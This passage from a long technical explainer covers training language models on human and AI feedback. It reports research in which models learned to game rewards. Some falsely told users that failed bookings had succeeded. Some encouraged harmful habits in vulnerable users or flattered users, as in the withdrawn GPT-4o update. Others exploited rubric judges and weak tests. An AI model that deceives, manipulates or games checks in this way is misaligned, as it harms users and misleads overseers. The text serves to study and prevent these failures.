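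The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and gave raters little time. The programming result also needs a caveat, because its reward was a weak coded test. It shows that a policy can exploit the kind of checking people do in ten minutes, even when no reward model has learned the raters' habits.

Hidden unit tests would catch much of the coding assistant's broken code, but they don't check its explanations. If raters reward an explanation for sounding confident that the code handles the noon bookings correctly, the assistant can learn to sound confident whether or not it does.

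### Training on users' approval

Ordinary users provide thumbs up and down for free, and a chatbot usually has more information about them than about a paid rater. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could happen when a company trains on this feedback, using other language models as the users. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, an open model that had already been through safety training, on these ratings using KTO.

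They tested four situations in which a user might reward bad behaviour:

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| A booking fails, and the user cannot see the error | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences |
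| A user asks about politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar experiments with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters had similar results.

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also tried a mixture of simulated users in the first situation. Only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, and the background descriptions of those users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else set the two groups apart.

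Feedback from the majority of users could not protect the vulnerable minority because the policy bases each reply on the conversation. It earns the highest average reward by giving each kind of user what that kind of user rewards. This targeting is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, and a change in how the model treats them can move the average approval rate by at most two points.

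The remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety data did not reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

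When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Training had distorted the model's reasoning towards justifying whatever earned a high reward, even though the model had not written out its reasoning during training.

The simulated users may have been easier to exploit than real people, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations are unrealistic. Paid raters are also harder to exploit because the model usually has no information about who will judge it. It can exploit weaknesses most raters share but cannot tailor its replies to one person.

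### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, then had to withdraw it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its existing rewards, and had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company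 called this an early assessment and gave no results from training without the thumbs-based reward, so the size of that reward's contribution is unclear.

Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
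- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy did not come up explicitly in their testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it in a trial, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check for flattery because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between versions and how much people used the model. These depend on much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, so if users like flattery, both the reward and the trial will favour it.

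By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In the first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let users adjust the assistant's personality. In the second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the user trial looked good. This last change matters most because it lets a few informed testers overrule the approval of many users.

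### Whether sycophancy has fallen

The evidence from 2026 does not show a general decline. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), describes a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March. They gave 11 models real requests for personal advice and compared the replies with people's. People sided with the writer 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. Some reports say "49% more often", a much smaller difference, but Lee points out that the most agreeable model's rate of 94% was 55 points above the human rate, which fits the percentage-point reading.

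The researchers also used about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Most commenters had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

That study compares models with people at one point in time. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), reports on another Stanford study, which tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Almost half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Three got worse, including sycophancy.

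Such trends depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. A model could become better at defending a correct answer while still telling users they were right to quarrel with a friend. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and observes that current research doesn't check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Even so, the measurements from 2026 give little reason to think the problem has gone away on its own.

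### Better-informed raters and outcome checks

Many of these errors come from what raters don't know or don't have time to check, so it is reasonable to argue that developers should inform raters better or reward outcomes instead of impressions. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports this, because the correct answers in their reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. People can therefore judge such questions well if they have enough time.

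Wen and colleagues also trained policies with rewards based on the true answers or, for programs, the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Accuracy improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. The new arguments in the reading task were generally unconvincing, because this training rewarded only the answer, whereas the earlier training had rewarded persuading raters.

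But careful judgement is expensive. At $100 an hour, ten minutes of a programmer's time costs about $17, and ten minutes was not enough to catch the errors in that study. Outcome checks also have to be thorough. The programming policy learned to mislead people when its reward was an outcome check with only two easy tests.

Some outcome measures have the same weakness as the original judgements. OpenAI's plan to value long-term satisfaction may reduce flattery when bad advice has consequences that users notice. But in an experiment with 2,405 people that Lee describes, those who talked to a sycophantic AI became surer they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. If these effects last beyond one conversation, satisfaction measured months later could still favour sycophantic models.

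Giving raters more information also doesn't settle matters of taste. A rater who knows a reply is flattering may still like it, so the team has to decide in its instructions whether flattery should count against a reply.

The coding assistant's team can test part of the assistant's candour with an outcome check if it writes some of the requests itself. Each request would leave one decision open, such as how to treat the noon bookings. The team would run the returned function to see which assumption the assistant made, then ask raters only whether the explanation mentions that assumption. An explanation that leaves it out fails, however long or confidently worded it is.

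The team needs a different check for clarity. It could give the explanation, without the code, to a programmer who has not seen the function and ask what the function will do with a particular list of bookings. If running the function shows that the prediction was wrong, the explanation was unclear, incomplete or false, even if the programmer enjoyed reading it. This takes longer than choosing between two explanations, so the team would probably do it only for a sample and use the results to check whether its ordinary comparisons reward the right things.

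## Using models in place of some human raters

A programmer has time to test only a sample of the assistant's explanations, but a language model can read them all cheaply. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more, while a strong model's judgement costs less than one cent. AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater, has therefore become a standard method. People still decide what counts as good by writing principles or criteria. A model judges outputs by them, and its judgements either train a reward model or serve as the reward directly.

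### Sixteen principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced this approach at Anthropic to make an assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful replies. They wrote 16 principles. One of them tells the model to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The procedure had five steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour.
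2. The model criticizes its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. It does this four times.
3. SFT trains a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two replies to each prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a random principle, and chooses A or B. The probabilities it gives to the two letters become the label.
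5. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning continues as in RLHF.

The feedback model labelled 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The team still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the method replaced only some of the raters.

Keeping the feedback model's probabilities worked much better than recording only the winner. But when the model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give extreme replies. The researchers got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In a Bradley–Terry model, that keeps the target gap between two rewards below about 0.41.

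Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than similarly helpful assistants trained on human labels. It also explained its objections, whereas the earlier assistants had often just refused. The comparison favored the new assistant because the human labels came from Anthropic's earlier project, which had rewarded evasive refusals, while the crowdworkers in the final comparison had instructions to prefer an explanation. Human raters with better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

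But changing a principle is much easier than collecting a new set of human labels. When trained for too long, the assistant became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions, which seemed to help. Principles are also easier to inspect, because a person can read 16 sentences but can't read tens of thousands of labels and work out what they reward overall. It is harder to see how the model interprets the principles.

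### Changing only the judge

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a fairer comparison. They had the language model PaLM 2 label datasets of paired outputs that people had already labelled. They trained one policy on the human labels and another on the model's, and asked people to judge the two policies' outputs.

| | Supervised model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
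|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies that people rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the policy trained on human feedback with the one trained on AI feedback, they had no clear preference on summaries or helpfulness. PaLM 2 labelled each pair twice, once in each order, because models can favour a reply for its position. Using a judge the same size as the policy also worked, and the resulting summaries won 68% of comparisons against the supervised model's. Training on human and AI labels together was no better than training on human labels alone.

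In another version, the researchers left out the reward model and had the judge score each new reply from 1 to 10 during training. This worked at least as well, and it avoids relying on a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes.

Lee and colleagues estimated that the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But they used the same number of labels for both policies, so the experiment doesn't show how the two sources compare on equal budgets.

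### The same money spent on people or models

In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues tested using models to write and judge comparisons. They calculated that a synthetic comparison cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarization, against their price of $1.30 for a human one. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations or posts and two candidate replies or summaries for each. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, then judged each pair 32 times, with the order shuffled, and the majority decided the label. Judging accounted for almost the whole cost. For helpfulness, it cost $1,053, while writing all the text cost $16.

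The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought either 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

| | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data had most of its effect | Within a few hundred dollars | Within $100 |
| Human data, up to $1,000 | Little change | Little change for two models, worse for the third |
| Human data, $13,000 | Beat the best synthetic result for two of three models | Below the best synthetic result for all three |

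On summaries, for example, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data.

Buying more synthetic data soon stopped helping. When the budget for Olmo 3 7B reached $1,000, its win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. One small model wrote all the synthetic examples and one judge assessed them, so later examples probably added little new.

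On average, almost no mixture of human and synthetic comparisons beat the better of the two sources alone, and several did worse than both. The researchers divided $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% on human data. Synthetic comparisons are so cheap that the mixture with 95% spent on human data still contained nearly seven of them for every human one. The researchers did not try to select the comparisons where a human opinion would help most.

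There are several reasons not to read the study as a general verdict against human raters:

- A language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the final results. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries the figures were 78%, 66% and 60%. With only 50 comparisons, each figure could easily be off by 12 points.
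- The human price came from another project. The conclusions held for prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but some teams pay much less. At ten cents, the lowest price in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the $13,000 dataset would have cost $1,000.
- The human datasets were old or of uneven quality. One inferred its preferences from Reddit votes, and the summaries dated from 2020.

The two sources differed in who wrote the answers as well as who judged them, so the age of the data matters. SFT on the preferred summaries in the human dataset teaches a model to write like people and systems from 2020, while the synthetic summaries came from a model released in 2024. When Lee and colleagues kept the outputs the same and changed only the judge, human and AI labels worked about equally well on summaries. Much of the synthetic data's advantage may therefore come from better writing. The models trained on synthetic data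 also gave shorter answers than those trained on human data, so a judge's preference for longer answers cannot explain their success.

For a small team with everyday tasks and a few hundred dollars, synthetic data is still the obvious place to start. Lambert gives similar advice, but expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI feedback the reverse. Human raters share more errors than "low bias" suggests, but he is right to warn about bias in models. When Qwen voted 32 times on each helpfulness pair, an average of 92% of its votes matched the majority, which is evidence of low noise but not of low bias.

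### Asking experts for criteria

A doctor who compares two answers judges only that pair. If the doctor writes a rubric instead, a model can use it to check every answer the policy produces.

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses a language model to check answers in 5,000 health conversations against rubrics written by physicians. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop the benchmark.

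Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such scores into a training reward:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge either checked each criterion separately, as in the formula, or read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, but it makes it harder to see why a response received its reward.

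To compare sources of rubrics, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

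Rubrics that a model wrote from good answers were about as useful as rubrics written by people. An expert can therefore answer the question and let a model extract the criteria. The low score for SFT also suggests that an expert's answer can be more useful as a source of criteria than as an example to imitate.

However, that comparison favours rubrics because HealthBench scores answers with rubrics. In the study's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini also supplied the reward and graded the results, so a policy could have scored higher by learning to exploit that judge's weaknesses. The improvement of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test is more reassuring, since a persuasive style doesn't raise the score on that test.

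### How a policy games a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this concern is justified. They trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the criteria on which the policies had newly earned credit.

With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the share of new credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. On science questions it rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The mistaken credits fell into three groups of similar size:

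- The criterion required several things, and the answer contained only some of them.
- The answer never made the required point, but the judge inferred it.
- The answer mentioned the right topic without making the specific claim.

A better judge reduces these errors, but a policy can also exploit what the rubric leaves out. On medical questions, the panel of three models compared answers from the original model and the policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

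The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% depended on avoiding errors and other faults. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this explanation rests on correlations, and they ran each configuration only once. The panel also consists of models, although it agreed with medical and science experts about as often as experts agree with one another.

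Two recent methods try to make rubrics harder to game. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. It describes the other method, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), as removing a random selection of criteria at every step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. Neither method can supply a criterion that nobody thought of. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written criteria about pitfalls made no difference to their results, and suggest that anticipating a model's worst mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise.

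### Five criteria for the coding assistant

For the calendar function, a programmer might write the rubric below. Explanation A is clear and candid. Explanation B is clear but omits the noon bookings. Explanation C covers everything, but it also includes the false claim that the function handles bookings that cross midnight, and it ends with a general warning.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
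| Says how the code treats a booking that starts exactly when another ends | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says that the request left this open | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Describes what the function returns in words a colleague could follow | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a false claim about what the code does | −5 | No | No | Yes |
| Includes a warning that would fit any program | −2 | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.56** | **0.61** |

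Mahmoud and colleagues' version of the formula also gives credit for avoiding each fault. The absolute values of the weights add up to 18. B earns 3 points for clarity and 7 for avoiding both faults, for a score of 10/18. C scores 11/18.

C therefore scores higher than B, although a false statement about midnight could do more harm than leaving out noon. The programmer can correct this by giving the fourth criterion a weight more negative than −6. An empty explanation would score 7/18, or 0.39, for avoiding both faults, but training compares replies to the same prompt, so the empty explanation would still lose to all three replies.

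The first two criteria are separate because a judge might give full credit to an answer that meets only half of a combined criterion. The first also requires a specific statement, so "adjacent bookings are handled correctly" should not earn the points. The team should give the judge the results of running the function on adjacent bookings, since otherwise it has to work out from the code whether the explanation is true.

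This rubric fits only one request. Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they used the same generic criteria for every prompt, so each request needs some criteria of its own. Clinicians in an earlier example took 17.7 minutes per rubric, and at that rate the team could write about 250 in its 75 hours. It could write more with a template. If the programmers write requests that each leave one known decision open, only the first two criteria have to change, which might take a minute or two.

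### Which judgements should still go to people

A team can save its human raters for the items that a model is likely to get wrong, rather than mixing human and AI labels at random, which did not help Banerjee and colleagues. Miranda and colleagues proposed this kind of routing in 2024. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having people label selected comparisons and a model label the rest. Lambert reports that the best results on broad tests, which include some reasoning tasks, come from giving people a set of hard cases and leaving most of the data to a model.

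Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, set out a way to find the hard cases:

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. The software ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it was given.
4. People label pairs near the bottom of the ranking, where the labels are often wrong. The software simply reverses the labels at the very bottom.
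5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and the cycle repeats.

On two public datasets, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. At that rate, the 900 comparisons the coding team can afford would support a dataset of roughly 13,000 to 15,000 pairs.

The method works best on errors that don't fit the pattern of the other labels. If the first model always prefers confident explanations, the reward model will learn that preference too, and the wrong labels will rank near the top, where people check fewer than one pair in a thousand. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out a related problem in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*: a comparison that looks very informative about people's preferences may mostly reflect the judge's bias. Their method accounts for that bias when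 it chooses what people should label.

*CropReward* (2026), a project on cropping photographs, takes a more cautious approach. Five models vote on each pair, but people provide every final label without seeing the votes. Two people judge the pair if the models are unanimous, and six do if the models split three to two. Having people label every pair saves less money, but it can reveal errors that all five models share.

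*HyPAC* (2026) sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person, and aims to minimize cost while keeping errors below a set limit. It generally treats the human label as correct, which makes more sense for questions with a right answer than for matters of taste.

A team also has to consider whose preferences the model predicts badly. Ding and colleagues proved that choosing labels to maximize average accuracy can leave one group poorly represented, even when the budget could have met every group's needs. Their method gives extra weight to people whose preferences the data represents poorly and to any group the developers want to prioritize. In their experiments, using true labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. These training experiments used simulated people, so real users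 could be harder to predict. For the coding assistant, the method would favour asking beginners if the model already predicts experienced programmers' choices well.

### What model judges inherit

Language models learn from human writing, and often from human ratings, so a model judge can favor long or confident replies, as human raters can. Lambert notes that models also tend to rate their own replies above those of other models. Using a judge from a different model family than the policy should reduce that problem, but the two may still share biases from similar training data.

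A model judge can also make a preference look more settled than it is. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their doubts about unstable human answers to Constitutional AI and any other method that treats human judgements as the truth. If people have no firm view on which of two replies is better, a model may still pick the same one every time, so its consistency is not evidence of what people want.

Model judges have advantages when the criterion is clear and checking takes time. A model can compare every sentence of an explanation with the code and the test results, which a rater with five minutes often can't. People still have to set the priorities, such as putting candour before clarity. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group should develop such principles in future. Lambert reports that Anthropic has since experimented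 with principles written by outside groups.

Some questions are also about people's own experience. For example, a model can predict whether a beginner will understand an explanation, but the only way to find out is to ask beginners to use it.

The coding team might therefore spend 10 of its 75 hours writing rubrics and setting their weights, and 50 hours on about 600 comparisons. It should mostly choose comparisons on which model judges disagree, but pick at least 100 at random, because otherwise it would miss errors that all the judges share. The last 15 hours would go to about 90 ten-minute clarity tests, in which a programmer predicts the function's output from the explanation alone.

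## Checking the learned reward and deciding when to stop training

The coding team will also need comparisons and clarity tests to decide when to stop training, because a policy's learned reward can keep rising after its explanations have stopped improving, and even while they get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Tracking overoptimisation with people takes a huge number of judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model instead of human judges. The researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on the labels. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller models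 and scored the replies with the gold model. During training, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

The shape of the curve depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward closely followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects how quickly the policy improves early on and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gains. (This β is not the price in the KL penalty.) For best-of-n selection, which samples n replies and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, the formula was R = d(α − βd).

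Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run. The slope of the curve, α − β − β log d, reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. The curve therefore peaks at d ≈ 4.5, a KL distance of about 20.

| KL distance | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

A KL distance of 20 only requires each token in a 200-token explanation to become about 11% more likely. The curve is also fairly flat near its peak, so the team doesn't have to stop exactly there. Stopping at any KL distance between 10 and 40 keeps over 90% of the best possible gain.

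Finding the right region is harder. If β were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from a KL distance of 20 to 41. Gao and colleagues found that β shrinks as the reward model gets larger, so a distance that was safe in one project may be wrong for another. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Collecting four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not. Today's reward models start from much more capable language models and may need fewer comparisons, but a few hundred are still a weak basis for a long training run.

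In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The gold model was right by definition, so the experiment leaves out errors that raters share, such as mistaking confidence for accuracy.

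### Direct methods and newer models

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. With a weak KL penalty, the win rate judged by GPT-4 often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two replies' implied rewards, deteriorated less than DPO.

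Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward showed which ones wrote better summaries. A team that uses DPO should therefore save several versions of the model during the first pass through the data and compare their outputs.

More comparisons let training go further, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule in which the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

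√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance. Moving further than about log M is no longer worthwhile. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data roughly doubles the useful distance and increases the gain by about 40%. The rule fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. However, the researchers selected or reweighted finished replies instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels.

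Experiments that train current models still find overoptimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories, with other Qwen3 models judging pairs of new stories throughout training. A gold model trained on Reddit votes rated the stories on a scale like the one used for chess players. With judges that reasoned before answering, policies lost an average of 130 points between their best version and their last, which means the best version would win about 68% of comparisons with the last. With judges that answered immediately, they lost 60 points. Stopping too soon was also a risk, since the weakest KL penalty in the study produced the highest gold ratings.

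### Before training

The team can start by testing the reward model on held-out comparisons, which it has kept out of the training data. Even a perfect reward model won't score 100%, because some of the labels are wrong. An agreement rate of 73% suggested earlier that each rater is right 84% of the time. In that case, a reward model that is right with probability q matches a rater's choice with probability

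0.84q + 0.16(1 − q)

A perfect reward model would score 84%, and one as good as a single rater would score 73%. A score of 70% would mean the model is right about 79% of the time. If raters guess on the hardest pairs, the ceiling is lower than 84%. A score well above the ceiling may mean that the same requests appear in both the training and test sets.

With 100 test pairs, the measured accuracy could easily be off by nine points. That many pairs are enough to spot a broken reward model but not to choose between two decent ones.

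Average accuracy can also hide a serious flaw. Bai and colleagues tested a reward model on comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it chose the better reply 86% of the time, while humans averaged 75%. But in its three most confident mistakes, it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer explained US presidential elections but gave the wrong number of electors. The coding assistant's reward model could make the same mistake when an explanation admits to a guess.

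To look for such flaws, the team can take 50 explanations and make two copies of each, adding only padding to one and only opening praise for the user's question to the other. Neither copy should earn a higher reward than the original. Even a small increase matters, because training can turn a slight preference into a habit. *RM-Bench* (2024) offers some evidence that this kind of test is useful. Policies tended to be less biased towards style when their reward models were better at putting substance before style on the benchmark's hardest pairs.

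### During training

KL distance is easy to monitor because software can calculate it from the policy's probabilities, but a single limit works poorly across all runs. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL distance than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, and a policy can also change in ways unrelated to quality. The team should note the KL distance at which its earlier runs peaked and check more often as a new run approaches it.

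A second reward model can show when the policy has begun to exploit the first. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. One supplied the reward, while the other scored the policy's replies without influencing training. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. They also found that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

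This check misses errors that both reward models share. If the same raters supplied both halves of the data, both models may reward flattery. Splitting the data also leaves each model with half as many comparisons, which is a serious loss for a team with only 600. Such a team could use a language model from a different family as the second judge.

To catch shared errors, people have to compare snapshots, which are versions of the policy saved during training. The learned reward predicts the results of these comparisons. If a snapshot's replies score one point higher than the starting model's, raters should prefer them about 73% of the time. When Bai and colleagues checked, the predicted rates were much too high. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored replies to stored prompts, whereas crowdworkers had held live conversations. A team should therefore have the reward model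 score the same replies that raters see before concluding that the policy is exploiting the reward.

A win rate based on 100 comparisons can easily be off by ten points. Comparing a new snapshot directly with the best earlier one detects small differences better than comparing each with the starting model. A simple stopping rule is to end training after two checks in a row without a clear improvement, then return to the earliest snapshot that did as well as the later ones. The team should choose the rule before training starts, because continuing is tempting while the learned reward is still rising.

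### After training

The highest win rate among several snapshots is also likely to be an overestimate. If five snapshots are equally good and each faces 100 comparisons, the luckiest will look about six points better than it is. The chosen snapshot needs a new test, with new prompts and raters who did not contribute to the training data. The raters should see the replies in random order and not know which model wrote which. Using new raters can also show whether the policy has only learned the tastes of the old ones. It takes at least 400 comparisons to distinguish a win rate of 55% from an even split.

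Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, as an outside reference for judging the model. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, but the researchers warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

Blind raters can still like the wrong things, as users of the flattering GPT-4o update did, so the team also needs to check outcomes. When an answer key exists, these checks can cover a whole training run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes logging whether each of the 25,600 answers a policy gave during each run was correct. With the paper's method, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The coding team can't do this for everything, but it can run hidden unit tests, check whether explanations mention the assumption about noon bookings, and repeat the ten-minute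 clarity tests.

Some faults appear only after weeks of use. A user may give an explanation a thumbs up on the first day and discover three weeks later that a hidden assumption has caused a double booking. To measure such faults, the team could give the new version to a random half of its users, keep the others on the old one, and count how many of the assistant's functions each group has to repair within a month. The assistant's charm is also less likely to affect this count than to affect satisfaction scores.

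### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy works well for some purposes, such as picking the best of several answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. On most of them, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on other tasks, and the models' test scores predicted the results well (a correlation of 0.87).

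Benchmark scores were much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results if they suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they had been built from a different model than the policy. Using different prompts for the reward model and the policy also hurt results. The researchers advise teams to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of simply downloading it.

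Earlier work had found similar problems. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that more accurate reward models generally produced better policies, but that results varied considerably among reward models of similar accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

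One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. A reward model that gives a good explanation 0.51 and a bad one 0.49 ranks them correctly, but such a small gap does little to change the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the rewards for a policy's likely outputs have low variance, however accurately they are ranked. They also trained policies with reward models that differed in accuracy and variance, again using a gold model as the truth. The table shows three of them.

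| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs | Variance of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
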